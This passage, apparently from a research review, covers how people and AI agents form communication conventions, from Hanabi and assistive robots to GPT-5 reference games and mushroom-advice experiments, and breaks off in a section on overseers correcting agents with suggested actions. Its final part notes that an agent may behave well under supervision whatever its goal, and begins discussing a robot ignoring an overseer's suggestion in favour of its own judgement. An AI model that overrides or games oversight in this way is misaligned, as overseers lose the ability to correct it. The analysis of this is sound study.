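The absence of a hint can also mislead people. In the games with AI partners, people sometimes played cards that no hint had pointed to, and 84% of these plays failed, compared with a literal prediction of 72%. This is probably because these partners tend to point to playable cards, so a card they pass over is less likely than average to be playable. When experienced people played together, such plays failed only 22% of the time, compared with a prediction of 69%.

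In October 2026, Fukushima and Puphal explained much of that success by sorting the plays according to situation. In the most common situations, people and off-belief agents had similar gaps. For a card played immediately after a colour hint, the gap was 41 points for people and 40 for level-5 agents. The largest difference came from hints that point to one card but mean another. In one such convention, called a finesse, Alice points to a card that isn't playable yet, and Bob concludes that an unhinted card in an agreed position in his hand must be the missing one, so he plays it.

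People played an unhinted card right after a colour hint to a different card 193 times. The literal probability of failure was 69.6%, but only 5.7% of the plays failed. Level-5 agents rarely make this play and gain little when they do. A second collection of 1,858 games from the same community, released with the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, showed the same pattern. One possible explanation is that off-belief agents learn to treat a hint as information about the cards it touches. The community, by contrast, explicitly teaches the finesse.

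This finding also raises a doubt about simulated human partners. The imitations that Fukushima and Puphal trained on human games kept the conventions that people share with the agents but lost the specifically human ones. An agent could therefore do well with an imitation and still misunderstand a real player's finesse.

### Steering an AI at a first meeting

A suggested action has one advantage over the light in the guessing game because its button is labeled, so "west" means west even to a person and an agent who have never met. Any meaning beyond the label is much less reliable. Suppose a person presses "west" twice to tell a robot to keep going west. One robot might take the second press as a request for two steps, another might take it as stronger evidence that the target is in the west, and a third might ignore it as a duplicate. Until the person knows how this robot interprets a double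 press, the safe choice is to wait and press "west" again whenever the robot is about to turn away.

Some inferences don't require an agreement. The robot that Asmar and Kochenderfer simulated works out in which situations it would have gone west itself. A level-2 agent reasons similarly when it considers why a partner who takes hints literally would choose this one. In the situations that people and off-belief agents share, human play was much closer to level 2 than to level 1, and not significantly closer to level 5 than to level 2. One step of such reasoning may therefore cover much of what people and these agents have in common, at least in Hanabi. A person can count on an agent to reason this way only if its developers built or trained it to.

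Besides literal meaning, strangers can rely on signals both would choose independently, such as the tenth lever or a gesture towards the only object of its kind. But what seems obvious to a person may not be obvious to an agent. Many people would expect a red light to mean "stop", while an agent trained with other-play to treat all colours as interchangeable would give red no special meaning. Sriraman and colleagues also doubt that people always choose the option that stands out, because people often follow habits from earlier interactions.

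Language models might know more human conventions than these agents do, because they learn from text in which people explain such conventions. None of these experiments tested a language model. Even a model that can describe the finesse would have to recognise when a particular person is using it, and if it wrongly concludes that they are, it will act on a message the person never sent.

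## How people and machines build conventions over repeated interaction

A person who keeps working with the same agent can learn how it interprets a double press, and the agent can learn what that person means by one. As they succeed together, both become more certain of what each signal means, so the same few buttons can convey more information than they could at first.

### Learning one partner's code

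Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, model this with Bayes' rule. Each partner starts with expectations about people in general and adjusts them to the particular person:

Pr(code | history with this partner) ∝ Pr(history | code) × Pr(code | partners in general)

In Alice and Bob's guessing game with the light, suppose that half of all people switch it on for a cat, half switch it on for a dog, and everyone follows their own code 90% of the time. Bob learns the right answer after each round. The table shows what happens if Alice's signals keep fitting the code "on means cat".

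| Rounds so far | Bob's belief that "on" is Alice's code for cat | Chance that he reads the next signal correctly | Information in the next signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| 1 | 90% | 82% | 0.32 bits |
| 2 | 98.8% | 89% | 0.50 bits |
| Many | almost 100% | 90% | 0.53 bits |

After two rounds, the light gives Bob most of the information it can, given Alice's mistakes. If he knew from earlier partners that 80% of people use "on" for a cat, the light would give him 0.17 bits even at the first meeting. But if he never found out the right answers, he could learn nothing about Alice's code.

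Conventions are harder to form when both partners adapt. Suppose Alice switches the light on for a cat and Bob guesses "dog". Bob learns that Alice uses "on" for a cat, while Alice learns that Bob takes it to mean a dog, so each may now switch to the other's code. Hawkins and colleagues simulated 1,000 pairs with two objects and two words. Pairs that succeeded in the first round quickly settled on the code they had used. After an early failure, later choices determined which code the pair adopted. Because the simulated partners gave less weight to older rounds, early misunderstandings didn't cause trouble for long.

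The model also explains why people start with long descriptions and shorten them. Suppose a speaker knows two words that each have a 55% chance of meaning the right object to the listener. Using one word would mislead the listener 45% of the time, but using both would do so only when both are wrong, which happens 20% of the time. Half the time the words contradict each other and the listener learns nothing, which is better than forming a false belief. After a few successes, one word is enough. In experiments with people, a description such as "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" can shrink to "martini" after three to six repetitions.

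### Robots that teach their own conventions

A robot's designers often fix how it interprets a joystick, and users have to discover this by trial and error. As in the example with the glass and the mug, aiming to the outer side of an object identifies it better than aiming straight at it, but a new user may not know that. Jonnavittula and Losey (2022), in *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy*, let the robot teach this while it helps. The robot guesses the most likely goal, G\*, and chooses the movement *a* that would have been the clearest signal for it:

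maximise Pr(*a* | G\*) / Σ Pr(*a* | G), as long as *a* loses at most ε in value

Pr(*a* | G) is the probability that a user who follows the convention would make movement *a* for goal G. A larger ε lets the robot exaggerate more but makes its help less efficient. The user feels or sees the exaggerated movement and can copy it next time.

Twenty-seven people took part, in three groups of nine. One group got ordinary help, one got ordinary help and written instructions, and one used the teaching robot, which exaggerated. Participants reached for a soup can or a notepad three times in each of three layouts. Jonnavittula and Losey counted an attempt as successful if the person completed the task with fewer joystick inputs than the average participant. By this measure, the teaching robot's users did significantly better than those with ordinary help in all three layouts, and better than those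 with written instructions in two. The measure is relative, so it doesn't show how many inputs the convention saved.

Eight of the nine people with the teaching robot adapted after only one or two interactions. The ninth never adapted, and pushed against the robot to cancel its guidance. That behavior doesn't fit a proof in the same paper, which assumes that people copy the robot. The proof shows that the total number of wrong inputs stays below a fixed limit with teaching, but keeps growing slowly without it.

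Showing people the convention also worked better than telling them about it when the convention was unintuitive. People had to make small movements left and right to have the robot open a drawer, and larger ones for the soup can. They may find it hard to turn a written rule into the right movement.

The lesson did not carry over to a new layout, where the robot's confidence about the person's goal was only 2 to 4% higher than before the training. The robot gave no help in that test, so people had little reason to exaggerate. Conventions between people can be more general. *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025) reports that when 163 pairs of people described abstract figures to each other, their conventions extended to figures they had not discussed.

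### Robots that learn a person's habits

The machine can also adapt to the human. Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction*, built a robot that learns tasks its user repeats, such as opening a fridge. One neural network estimates the task from the user's recent joystick inputs, and another predicts what the user would do next. A third compares the current movement with earlier ones. If the movement looks unfamiliar, the robot returns control to the user.

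Ten people taught the robot to reach for a cup and open a drawer, doing each task nine times. After six repetitions, the robot recognised what they wanted and took the lead. Learning the new tasks did not make it forget two older ones. A standard shared-autonomy robot whose list of goals did not include the drawer pulled towards a notepad and got stuck. Learning from repetition avoids this, but the user has to steer through the whole task the first few times.

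A robot can learn faster if it starts with good expectations about people in general. *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots* (2021) describes a robot that asks the user which joystick input they prefer for a few sample movements. It infers the rest by assuming, for example, that a stronger push should produce a larger movement and that the opposite push should reverse it. When an earlier version, in *Learning User-Preferred Mappings for Intuitive Robot Control* (2020), lacked such assumptions, some people could not steer around an obstacle because no joystick input produced the direction they wanted.

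### Learning an input mapping from scratch

These robots still learn from labelled examples or complete demonstrations. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, used neither, and did not tell the system what its users were trying to do. Their method starts with a random mapping from inputs to actions and looks for one that maximises

I(X; S, S′) = H(X) − H(X | S, S′)

X is the user's input, S is the current state, and S′ is the next state. The score is high when people use many different inputs overall but consistently use the same input for the same change of state. If the keys of a keyboard are scrambled, a person can still type every letter, but they press keys less consistently, which lowers the score.

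Twelve people used a mouse to move a cursor to targets while a program rotated the mouse's direction by a random angle. The program tried up to 30 angles, with ten attempts at each. In less than 30 minutes, it found mappings that worked much better than random ones. It usually settled on either the normal direction or its opposite. People can get used to a fully reversed mouse, so consistency alone did not distinguish the two.

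One of the researchers also learned to steer a simulated moon lander with hand gestures. After 200 attempts, the researcher usually avoided crashing and sometimes landed. The mapping from gestures to controls had only eight adjustable numbers, the most in any of the experiments, so the results provide little evidence about complex agents.

The score can also mislead if it measures influence only one step ahead. In recordings from an earlier lander study, a helpful program often ignored the player's commands in order to prevent a crash. The commands then had little influence on the next moment but more on how the flight ended. When Reddy and colleagues measured how much information the commands carried about the next state, better performance went with lower scores. When they measured information about the end of the flight instead, better performance went with higher scores. Anyone using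 the score therefore has to choose the period over which to measure the person's influence.

A person also needs to understand the machine's signals. *LIMIT* (Christie and Losey, 2023) applies a similar idea to lights, sounds and air-filled bags used to guide a person. The program adjusts its signals until different messages lead to different human actions. In a study with 11 people, the learned light signals led them closer to a hidden target than a rival method did. The learned signals using sounds and bags got them there faster than the rival method, with about the same accuracy. One participant's errors with the lights fell after four interactions. The program had already been trained with simulated people, so it didn't have to learn everything from the participants.

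### People and GPT-5 describe the same figures

Much of the recent evidence on conventions with language models comes from reference games, in which one partner describes a picture and the other has to find it. These games show whether partners form conventions using words, but they don't directly test action suggestions, because a person with a four-button panel can't begin with a long description and shorten it later.

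In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs describe ten tangrams, figures made of simple geometric shapes. Each pair described every figure once in each of five blocks, swapped roles after every description, and saw whether the choice was right. Some of the 109 people played with each other and some with GPT-5, and GPT-5 also played with a copy of itself.

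| Pair | Accuracy, first block | Accuracy, last block | Words per description, first block | Words per description, last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | about 99% | 58 | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | between 20 and 58 | about 30 |

The two copies of GPT-5 started out no better than the mixed pairs but improved much more, so their later success depended on what they learned during the game. They also reused about twice as much of their earlier wording as the human pairs did.

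People mostly compared the figures to things, such as an ice skater, while GPT-5 mostly listed shapes and angles. Only 5% of descriptions between copies of GPT-5 relied on comparisons alone, against 68% between people. Speakers stayed closer to the previous description of a figure if it had worked, except when GPT-5 described a figure to a person, where success made no significant difference.

In a second experiment with 142 people, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use comparisons and to keep its descriptions short, shortening them further as the game went on. GPT-5 now reused successful descriptions, and mixed pairs used about as few words as human pairs. 59% of the people thought their partner was human, compared with 12% under the original prompt. The improvement in accuracy was only marginally significant (p = 0.04), and accuracy stayed well below that of human pairs. They suggest that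 the remaining gap comes from differences in how people and models see the figures.

This explanation fits the model of Alice and Bob. Like agents in self-play, two copies of GPT-5 have the same expectations about what a description means, so they need less evidence to agree. The researchers also refined the new prompt in games between copies of GPT-5, which may have favoured descriptions that are clear to GPT-5.

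Training may help where prompting does not. In a 2025 study by Vaduguru and colleagues, cited by Jones and colleagues, models formed conventions with human listeners after training that rewarded both success and short messages. The model always did the describing, so the study did not test whether it could pick up conventions that people proposed. Some people also struggle to form conventions. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025), which also trained models to form conventions, excluded 35.5% of its human speakers from the evaluation because their wording was too inconsistent.

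### Success without a shared history

Two studies from June 2026 help explain what models do when they play with copies of themselves. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) had pairs of GPT-5.2 and pairs of GPT-5.5 match pictures of 12 baskets in five rounds. One prompt told the models to be informative but concise, and the other told them to shorten their descriptions in later rounds.

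With the general advice, GPT-5.5 used an average of 710 words per round, and GPT-5.2 used 1,251. The direct order cut these averages by 76% and 63%, respectively. By the last round, GPT-5.5 used fewer than three words per basket and was still 97.5% accurate. The models could therefore use short labels, but they didn't work out from the general advice and repeated success that short labels would be enough. The two prompts also differed in other ways, such as the required output format, so the order to be brief may not explain the whole difference.

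Partners may use the same words without having learned them from each other. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, tested for this by combining rounds from two different pairs who had described the same figure at a similar point in the game. Among people, these artificial pairs had much less wording in common than real pairs, as expected if partners develop their own vocabulary. For GPT-5, almost every turn contained shared wording in both the real pairs (97.9%) and the artificial ones (98.2%).

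GPT-5 pairs still succeeded in 95% of rounds by giving full descriptions every time, at about 59 tokens per turn compared with 7 for people. They averaged about two turns per correct guess throughout, while human pairs needed 3.9 in their first 20 rounds and 2.6 over the whole session. This comparison calls for caution because a GPT-5 session ended as soon as the model gave away the answer. The models described each figure only 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 for people, so they had less opportunity to shorten their descriptions.

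A partner that succeeds by relying on complete descriptions is little help to a person with a limited set of signals, because the person's short signals do not become more informative as the two keep working together.

### When the model or the user changes

A pair can lose what it has learned if either partner changes. Suppose Bob has spent two rounds learning that Alice uses "on" for a cat, and someone with the opposite code replaces her. If Bob doesn't notice, he will get the next round wrong 90% of the time, whereas if he started afresh, he would be wrong half the time. He needs two rounds that fit the new code to bring his error rate down to 50%.

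People usually avoid this mistake when they know their partner has changed. Hawkins and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment by Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, in which the researchers replaced the listener after six rounds. The speakers went back to long descriptions, then shortened them again with the new partner. In a later experiment with groups of eight, people gradually carried their conventions over to new partners as they met more members of the group. An agent could do the same by updating its expectations about people in general after each new user.

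It also helps if the agent stores its conventions with a partner separately from the rules of the task. *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2021) proposes one component for each, so that when the partner changes, the agent keeps the rules and relearns only the conventions.

A software update causes the opposite problem, because the user stays the same and the agent changes. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned over a year that an AI's advice on elderly patients is reliable. If an update makes the AI more accurate overall but worse on those patients, the doctor may follow bad advice and the team may do worse than before. The paper proposes adding a penalty in training to help keep the new version compatible with what users have learned, although this can reduce its accuracy. In that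 example the AI makes suggestions and the person decides, but an update could cause the same problem for someone who has learned how a robot reacts to a double press.

Chat records suggest that people start experimenting again after an update. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examined 246 users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Their wording had become very stable in their last sessions with the old model, but in their first sessions with the new one it varied about as much as a typical new user's. Some of this may have been curiosity, since they had chosen to try GPT-4. An overseer who has to relearn an agent's reactions during real work would be sending signals whose effects they can't yet predict.

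## Suggested actions compared with instructions and descriptions

A person who no longer knows how an updated agent reacts to a double press could tell it, "a double press means keep going". If the agent understands the sentence, the two can skip the trial and error. But an explanation would add nothing when a robot only needs to turn left now. In 2022, Sumers and colleagues modelled when a person should tell an agent what to do and when to describe what has value.

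### One decision or many

In the model, a guide advises a tourist who picks mushrooms. Each mushroom's value is the sum of its colour and texture values. Green adds 2 and blue subtracts 2, while spots add 1 and stripes subtract 1. Red and solid add 0. The tourist doesn't know any of these values. They visit H patches, each with three different mushrooms, and take one from each patch.

The guide sees only the first patch and can say one thing. An instruction names a mushroom to take. The tourist follows it wherever that mushroom grows and otherwise picks at random. A description gives the value of one colour or texture. The guide wants to maximise

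U = (1/H) × reward in the first patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in a later patch

Suppose the first patch has a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a solid red one (0) and a spotted blue one (−1). In the table, we assume the tourist takes whatever looks best and breaks ties at random. The first row adds an action suggestion, which, taken literally, applies only to the first patch.

| The guide's message | First patch | Each later patch | Total, 1 patch | 2 patches | 4 patches | 10 patches |
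|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That one" (pointing at the spotted red) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Take the spotted red mushroom" | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 3.25 |
| "Blue is worth −2" | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.5 | 1.46 | 3.39 | 9.18 |
| "Green is worth 2" | 0 | 1.29 | 0 | 1.29 | 3.86 | 11.57 |

If the tourist will visit only one patch, the guide should name the mushroom to pick. For two patches, the guide should warn about blue mushrooms, even though the tourist then has to guess between the two red ones. For three or more, the guide should describe green mushrooms, although none grow in the first patch.

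The instruction does badly in later patches because any particular mushroom grows in only a third of patches. Even the best instruction for later patches, "take the spotted green mushroom", earns only 0.75 per patch, while a tourist who knew every value would average 1.75.

Sumers and colleagues simulated all 84 possible first patches and found the same pattern. Instructions also became more useful when the tourist had more mushrooms to choose from, because a single feature was then less likely to identify the best one. Naming an action therefore works best when the agent has many options and a person watches every decision.

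### What people told the tourists

In an online experiment, 99 participants each advised 28 tourists, each of whom would visit one, two or four patches. The participants chose their advice from menus of nine instructions and 16 descriptions. As the model predicts, they mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting one patch and descriptions to those visiting two or four.

An agent can also consider why the guide chose a particular message. "Take the spotted red mushroom" suggests that the guide likes spots or red, or dislikes something about the other mushrooms in the patch. An agent that took people's messages literally would earn an average of 0.79 in a later patch, while one that inferred the guide's values from them would earn 0.94.

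The gain came entirely from instructions, which earned 0.42 more with this inference. Descriptions earned 0.07 less, because the inference modeled guides as exaggerating, but people mostly told the truth. An agent could make the same kind of inference from a suggested action and recover some of what a description would have conveyed. In this experiment, though, the agent knew exactly which features could matter and which mushrooms the guide was looking at.

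The agent also had to judge how far ahead the guide was thinking. It earned 0.83 when it assumed every guide cared only about the first patch, and 0.94 when it treated an instruction as a sign of a short-term aim and a description as a sign of a longer-term one.

### Showing and telling

In the mushroom model, the guide and the tourist both know what "spotted" means. *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) tested what happens when a teacher and a learner see different things. The learner had eight seconds per round to steer a robot to objects worth between −10 and 10 points. The learner saw the objects' shapes and colours, which indicated their values. The teacher saw the values themselves, and some teachers also saw the shapes and colours. After each of ten rounds, the teacher either sent text messages or replayed the round while the learner watched. The table shows the average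 scores of 164 pairs.

| | Teacher sees shapes and colours | Teacher sees only values |
|---|---|---|
| Text messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

People who played alone, with no teaching, averaged 59, so messages from teachers who couldn't see the shapes and colours barely helped. These teachers mostly referred to an object's position or to the learner's earlier moves, which didn't help much in the next round. Demonstrations worked whether or not the teacher could see the shapes and colours, because most teachers simply played as well as they could.

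Words were more precise when both people saw the same features. Only learners who received such messages gave the right weight to the most valuable combination of colour and shape. Learners who watched demonstrations were more likely to conclude that circles were good in general.

*Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) varied the difficulty of the rule in a similar game. The objects differed in colour, shape and fill, and the rule for which ones were good depended on one to three of these features. Among 208 pairs, messages conveyed the rule more accurately than demonstrations, and their advantage grew with the rule's complexity. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to infer a simpler rule than the true one. With more complex rules, teachers found demonstrating easy, but their learners found the game hard. A second experiment with 284 pairs confirmed that messages, unlike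 demonstrations, are less effective when the teacher can't see the features.

People come to such games with a shared language. Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023), in *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, trained pairs of neural networks that started without one. The teacher network was given the value of every colour and shape. It sent the student network either a message of up to ten symbols or two examples of the best choice among three objects. Examples worked better with three colours and three shapes, but messages worked better with four to six of each, because students taught by examples did worse as the task grew.

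The number of possible signals doesn't explain this result, because a teacher could choose five examples in about 450 billion ways but could send only about 3 billion messages with five symbols. When the teachers had trained on only 5% of the possible value assignments, examples taught their students nothing. Messages still raised scores well above chance, even though one of these teachers used only two different messages. A choice between two messages carries at most 1 bit, but that bit probably indicated which features were good in general, so it helped with many choices.

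In the human studies, each demonstration was a whole round of play, which reveals more than a single suggested action. The examples the neural networks sent are closer to suggestions, since each showed one choice in one situation.

### Correcting a robot in words

In *No, to the Right* (Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2023), people steered a robot arm with a joystick and corrected it in words. The words changed what the joystick did. After "pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf", pushing the joystick moved the arm towards the book or the shelf. If the book reached the shelf at the wrong angle, the person could say "tilt down a little bit", and the joystick then controlled the angle.

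Twelve people each tried three desk tasks with this system and two others. One of the others had the same kind of joystick control but accepted only the first instruction, and the other carried out the instruction without joystick control. With spoken corrections, people grasped the object, moved it to the right place and completed the task significantly more often. Nobody used a joystick without giving an instruction, so the study shows that later corrections help but not how instructions compare with joystick control alone.

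More recent studies correct robots that act on their own. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failures of two robot models on unfamiliar instructions.

| Failure | Share of failing instructions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreads the instruction | 47–50% | Takes the bowl in the middle of the image, not the middle one in the row |
| Picks the wrong object | 22–25% | Takes a can when asked for the milk |
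| Has the right target but moves too far or too little | 22–23% | Gets stuck at a drawer because it doesn't reach low enough |
| Abandons a later step | 5–7% | Completes the first part of a task and stops |

In one system, a person watches a robot fail and writes one sentence, such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model translates the sentence into a direction, a size and a time window, and the robot adds this shift to its own movement. The system keeps only this correction to the robot's action and loses anything else the sentence might have expressed.

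Shifting the robot's movement was enough to correct errors of distance. When Kwon and colleagues moved a robot's base, its success at picking up and placing familiar objects fell to 10 out of 30 in each of two tests. One correction for each failing set of ten trials raised it to 30 out of 30 in both. With a new object, the score rose from 2 to 24. The robot failed every time at folding a shirt and stacking boxes, with or without a correction. Over 70% of the failing instructions in their survey involved a wrong target or plan, and a person can't convey "the other bowl" by shifting the robot's movement. They could steer the arm to the other bowl step by step, but then they would be doing the task themselves.

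The robot also does not learn from the correction. In one simulated task, blindly replaying a correction fixed 5 of 9 failures but turned 8 of 41 successes into failures. By contrast, the system in *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) turns people's spoken corrections into reusable skills. With a library of earlier skills, the robot needed less human help to reach the same success rate.

### Written advice between people and models

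A person can also write advice before the agent has even started. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, had 120 people play simple video games whose rules they had to discover. Some read a message from an earlier player first. A computer model played the same ten games. It represented possible rules as short programs and updated its belief in each set of rules T from its experience E and the message L:

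Pr(T | E, L) ∝ Pr(E | T) × Pr(L | T) × Pr(T)

A language model estimated Pr(L | T), the probability that someone who believed the rules were T would write message L. Asmar and Kochenderfer's robot uses the same reasoning to interpret a suggested action, but a message can be about any rule of the game, including rules about objects the player hasn't met yet.

Human advice reduced the median number of attempts needed from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the computer model. Warnings were especially useful. In four games, players who had read about a danger died 37 to 67% less often. In a game that required combining objects to make tools, players who received a message explaining this found the essential combinations 43 to 83% sooner.

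The computer model also wrote advice, which helped people about as much as human advice did. The model learned less from human messages than from model-written ones, partly because people used analogies such as "orange is like terminator".

### What a sentence can express

Najar and Chetouani distinguish advice that depends on the current situation from general advice, which includes all the information the agent needs and can therefore be given before the task. A suggested action always depends on the situation. The table gives examples of what this rules out, using the cleaning robot and the grid robot.

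| Content | Sentence | Limit of suggested actions |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | "If the kitchen is locked, wait" | The person can suggest waiting only once the kitchen is locked |
| Prohibition | "Never clean the nursery while the baby is asleep" | "Kitchen" shows that the kitchen is better, but not that the nursery is forbidden |
| Reason | "Go north to get around the wall" | "North" could also mean that the target is in the north |
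| Exception | "Clean every room except the nursery" | Suggesting the other rooms one by one doesn't exclude the nursery |
| Goal not yet in sight | "Turn left at the first fork and right at the second" | The panel has no button for a later turn |

The number of suggestions can grow quickly when the right action depends on a condition. Suppose an assistant drafts emails and can either send each one or ask first. Its owner wants it to ask whenever the recipient is outside the company. If emails differ in ten yes-or-no features, such as having an outside recipient or an attachment, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of email.

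If the assistant knows that the rule depends on one feature, only 20 rules are possible, since each feature could matter by being present or absent. Five suggestions of "send" or "ask" could identify the rule, but only if the right five kinds of email came up. If the assistant can't assume anything about the rule, it needs a suggestion for each of the 1,024 kinds. The instruction "ask before you write to anyone outside the company" works from the first email.

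Reasons help an agent apply advice to new cases. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* gives the example of a person who tells a robot to "close the gripper slowly so the baseball doesn't slip". A suggested speed would cover only that one grasp. The robot can use the reason to work out that it should also close the gripper slowly on other slippery objects, and that it can close it faster on a sponge.

### Where words do worse

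The robot failures that Kwon and colleagues collected also show how easily instructions are misunderstood. About half of the failing instructions failed because the robot misread a phrase such as "the middle bowl". In the study by Cui and colleagues, some people meant "tilt" and "rotate" from their own point of view and others from the robot's. The system also interpreted each sentence separately, so it couldn't understand "no, the other way". A button for turning the gripper clockwise avoids this ambiguity, provided its label shows the direction.

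The teachers who couldn't see the shapes and colours discovered that words also depend on shared concepts. A similar problem may explain why GPT-5 had trouble with people's descriptions of abstract figures. A suggestion such as "west" needs only a label that both sides understand.

General advice applies to more situations, so a mistake in it can also do more damage. Colas and colleagues found errors in 11% of the human messages. In one game, a message wrongly warned that green blocks were dangerous. The person and the computer model that received it avoided the blocks for the first three attempts, while other players touched them five times on average. A single bad suggestion would have wasted only one move, unless they had drawn a general conclusion from it.

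Words can arrive too late for fast control. Speech carries more information per second than button presses, but a listener often has to wait for the end of the sentence. The robot in Cui and colleagues' study received ten commands per second, so it could carry out about ten while someone said "no, to the right". Some participants did most of the task through spoken corrections and moved the arm along one axis at a time, which was slow. In the video games that Colas and colleagues used, advice hardly helped people when success depended on quick reactions.

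Many physical skills are also hard to put into words. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of teaching without speech in a study with eight people. Guiding the robot's arm by hand took the least effort and gave the best results on tasks that involved contact or precise angles. A joystick was best for picking up a peg. A person who guides the arm doesn't have to know the angle in degrees or find a word for the right amount of pressure.

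### Using words and actions together

Sumers, Ho and Griffiths suggested in 2020 that teachers could demonstrate the general behaviour first and then correct details in words. Robots can also learn from both in a single correction. Suppose a person pushes a robot arm up and away from a laptop. The push might mean "stay higher", "stay away from the laptop" or "stay away from me". If these are equally likely, the robot needs log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits to identify the right one. The words "watch the laptop" supply those bits, and the push shows how far away the arm should stay.

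*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that works this way. A language model extracts from the person's words which features matter and how the person's preferences differ from what the robot assumed. The system uses Bayes' rule to combine this information with the physical correction. In simulated driving and object handling, it reduced the error in the learned reward function by over 70% compared with using physical corrections alone or combining them with words in simpler ways.

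Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieRecover*, turn corrections into conditional rules. When a robot is about to fail, a person takes over, shows it a better movement and gives the reason in words. For example, the person might steer a mug around a coffee machine and explain that the two must not touch. A model that understands images and text then proposes a rule of the form

cost of a movement = gate × (correction + λ × task)

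The gate is 1 when the rule applies and 0 otherwise, so here it could be 1 only when the mug is close to the machine. The correction term penalises movements that bring the mug too close, and the task term penalises movements that take it away from the tray where it belongs. The number λ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

The system checks each proposed rule against all the corrections of the same type. It also uses the moment of each takeover to set the threshold for stepping in. It calculates how badly the robot was breaking the rule in the steps just before each takeover and sets the threshold at the lowest value, so the rule would have triggered every time a person took over. From then on, the robot generates several possible movements and chooses the one with the lowest predicted penalty.

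With five to eight corrections per task, real robots got 61.0% of the way through their tasks on average, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. The rules also worked when objects were in new positions or the surroundings had changed. The comparison between methods doesn't show how much the words contributed, but Bahety and colleagues argue that the robot needs both words and movements, because a movement alone doesn't show which property mattered and words alone don't tell the robot how to move.

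The robot can still choose only among movements its original model proposes. If none of them keeps the mug clear of the machine, a correct rule can't add one that does, and the person has to take over again.

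## What an overseer can correct with suggestions alone

How much an overseer can correct by only suggesting actions depends on whether the agent misjudges the situation, lacks a skill or pursues the wrong goal. Unlike a person standing next to a kitchen robot, the overseer can't take over when none of the agent's own actions will work.

### Three faults

| Fault | Example | What suggestions can repair | What they leave |
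|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudged situation | A robot looks for its target in the north when it is in the west | The belief, often after a few suggestions | Errors about things missing from the robot's model |
| Missing skill | A robot can't fold a shirt | The choice between movements it can already make | The missing skill |
| Wrong goal | A robot wants to clean the nursery while the baby sleeps | Each bad action that the overseer sees in time | The goal, unless the robot already considers the right one possible |

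Suggestions work best when the agent has only misjudged the situation. In Asmar and Kochenderfer's problem with four rocks, about three surprising suggestions let a robot score almost as well as if it had been told every rock's quality. The robot already had the right goal and the right action for every state, so it needed only a few bits of information about the world.

A missing skill is much harder to repair, because a suggestion names an action without showing how to carry it out. For example, the corrections Kwon and colleagues tested couldn't get a robot to fold a shirt. If a task breaks down into steps the agent can already perform, the overseer can suggest them one by one, but a task with 200 steps may then take 200 suggestions. The next similar task may take as many, unless someone trains the agent on a record of them. Even then, the record covers only the situations in which the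 overseer made suggestions.

When an agent has the wrong goal, it is difficult to tell whether suggestions have corrected that goal. An agent that follows every suggestion behaves well under supervision whatever its goal is, and many different reward functions fit the same suggestions. A few suggestions may be enough for the agent to identify the right goal if it is among the goals the agent considers possible. Otherwise, the agent will explain the suggestions some other way.

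### An obstacle or a wrong goal?

Suppose a delivery robot is driving down a corridor when the overseer unexpectedly presses "left". There may be an obstacle the robot can't see, or the robot may be heading for the wrong place. If neither is true, the press was probably a slip.

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of "left" | After one "left" | After a second "left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
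| Hidden obstacle | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Wrong goal | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Neither | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.02 |

The robot computes the last two columns with Bayes' rule. If errors on the two presses are independent, a second press almost rules out a slip. But an obstacle remains five times as likely as a wrong goal, because the overseer would be equally likely to suggest "left" in either case. However often the overseer repeats the suggestion, the probabilities of an obstacle and a wrong goal only approach 0.83 and 0.17.

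The overseer can help the robot distinguish between the explanations by responding at a point where they predict different responses. Once the robot has passed the place where the obstacle would be, it turns back towards its original destination. If there was only an obstacle, the overseer has no reason to object and would press "left" again with a probability of just 0.05, compared with 0.9 if the destination is wrong. A third "left" therefore raises the probability of a wrong goal from 0.16 to 0.78. Silence instead raises the probability of an obstacle to 0.95.

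The robot takes time to conclude that its goal is wrong, and until then it acts as if there were an obstacle. Even then, it doesn't know the right goal. A robot whose designers never allowed for a wrong goal can't reach that conclusion. After two presses it would be 97% sure that there was an obstacle, and it would attribute the third to another obstacle or a slip. With a single word such as "obstacle", the robot would have known from the start why the overseer was correcting it.

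### When ignoring a suggestion helps

If a suggestion looks like a slip, the robot could ignore it. Milli and colleagues measure what a robot gains by using its own judgement:

Δ = E[R(the robot's action) − R(the ordered action)]

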